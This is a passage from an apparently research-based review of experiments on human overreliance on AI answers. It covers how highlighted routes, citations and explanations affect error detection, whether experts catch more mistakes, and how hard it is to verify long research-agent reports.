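In an experiment with 340 people, the highlighted route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares). It made no detectable difference in the small mazes, as the researchers had predicted, or in the medium ones, where they had expected an improvement. In other experiments in the series, explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to follow. For example, a highlighted route takes less effort to check than a list of directions such as "left, up, right". People also relied less on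 wrong suggestions when a right answer earned them more money.

The results with sources partly fit this account. Blanchard and colleagues argue that sources make an answer easier to verify, whereas an explanation can make it feel complete without helping people evaluate it. Participants in the experiment with Theta could not search for themselves, so they could consult outside evidence only by opening a link. Most still didn't open one, perhaps because they were paid the same whether they were right or wrong. The contradictory explanation about Brazil did make the error easy to find, because participants only had to compare two numbers.

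However, information that takes less time to read doesn't always help people find errors. In the study by Irons and colleagues, people spent the least time with the AI explanation and missed the most errors. The similar images in Casolin and colleagues' study were also quick to look at, but they made people more likely to accept bad advice.

Defenders of the account could reply that these displays made reading easier without making verification easier. That is fair, but researchers would need to measure how much effort verification takes before an experiment. Otherwise, they could explain any result this way afterwards. Ford and Keane's typical examples suggest a second requirement. The evidence has to look different when the output is wrong, as a typical zero does beside a 6, or people can inspect it carefully and learn nothing.

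Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study that used *cognitive forcing* to make people think harder, for example by making them wait before they could see an explanation. This reduced overreliance on wrong predictions, but it also made people less willing to accept right ones.

### Unfaithful citations can still help

Some of the citations that helped people in these experiments could not have shown how the AI reached its answer. In the experiment with Theta, ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the researchers then attached sources found by a different system, Perplexity. In the study of news articles, a keyword search found the passages after the AI had produced its answer. Typical digits also had no role in the network's decision.

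If the goal is to find factual errors, a source can help even if the model never read it. For example, a page with Brazil's population can expose a wrong answer. The source must be relevant and accurate, and the reader must be able to notice that it contradicts the answer.

Prototype networks have the opposite problem. ProtoPNet's prototypes do affect its decision, but people who saw them still believed more than half of its wrong predictions. These experiments didn't test other tasks where faithful evidence may be more useful, such as finding out whether a model relied on a forbidden feature.

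People can easily mistake evidence that an answer is correct for evidence of how the model reached it. Before the main experiment, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine interpreted at least some of its responses as describing how it had reached an answer. One said, "I would think of the citation itself as an explanation", because it implied that the information had come from that source.

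### Whether experts would do better

Most participants in these experiments were online workers or students with little at stake. A doctor, lawyer or professional reviewer often knows enough to notice an implausible answer and has stronger reasons to check it. The verification-cost account therefore predicts that experts should catch more errors. The digit study offers some support because nearly everyone is an expert at reading digits, and participants rejected the network's mistakes even when they saw misleading examples.

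Other evidence suggests that knowledge doesn't always protect people from an AI's mistakes. Casolin and colleagues describe a study of bird identification by Morrison and colleagues in which experts were more susceptible than others to examples that matched the AI's wrong suggestion. Experts may find the suggestion more convincing because they can see real similarities that a beginner would miss.

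Evidence from medicine is harder to apply to this question. In a clinical experiment by Du and colleagues, which Casolin and colleagues also describe, clinicians accepted recommendations at similar rates whether they saw examples or explanations based on important features. Those rates combine right and wrong recommendations, so they don't show whether clinicians caught more errors. Blanchard and colleagues mention another experiment, in which medical students used ChatGPT for help with diagnoses. A warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how often they took its advice.

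Lawyers who cited invented cases in court filings had strong reasons to check them and could have done so easily. Some may have thought an error was too unlikely to justify the effort. But we can't tell from court records how often lawyers find a false citation before filing it.

Irons and colleagues expect that professional data curators might be less willing to accept AI explanations than their participants were. Testing this would require giving professionals realistic work with known errors and recording both the errors they miss and the correct outputs they reject. It would also help to record whether they opened the evidence, because an expert may reject an answer from memory rather than by using the citation.

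### Checking a long report

The outputs in these experiments were short. Theta's responses had fewer than 180 words, and the news-article study divided the AI's work into 15 separate answers. A reader of a research agent's report, by contrast, has to decide which claims to check.

Suppose a report has 50 citations, five of them wrong, and a reader checks five at random, the same 10% rate at which Ding and colleagues' participants checked cited answers. Even if every check is perfect, the reader has only about a 42% chance of finding a wrong one. Checking all 50 at the speed of the people who saw three passages would take about 28 minutes. Longer documents would probably take more time, because the articles in that experiment were short and written for the general public.

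Complex claims are also harder to check. In an exploratory analysis, Irons and colleagues separated simple answers, such as a location, from lists and summaries. The type of help made little difference to people's accuracy on the simple answers. On lists and summaries, people were significantly more accurate with the full article than with the AI explanation. They were also somewhat more accurate with the full article than with three passages, but this difference was not significant. These results suggest that retrieved passages may be less useful for checking the conclusions of a research report than for checking individual facts, because a short passage may leave out a qualification or a second finding that the reader needs.

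Contradictions also become harder to notice as outputs get longer. The two conflicting population figures in Theta's answer about Brazil appeared in the same paragraph, but in a long report such figures might be many pages apart. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues propose software that finds and highlights such contradictions for the reader.

The sources in the experiment were also better than those in many deployed products. All were real and relevant, and they tended to be accurate. If a link leads to a page that doesn't support the claim, a careful reader may notice, but someone who never opens the link may trust the claim more. The experiment didn't include bad sources, so it can't show which effect would be larger.

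Blanchard and colleagues report that descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people find errors in three kinds of task, whereas general warnings had weak and mixed effects. For a research agent, such a description might tell readers to spend their limited time checking dates or claims that combine several sources. The developer would first need to know which claims the agent most often gets wrong.
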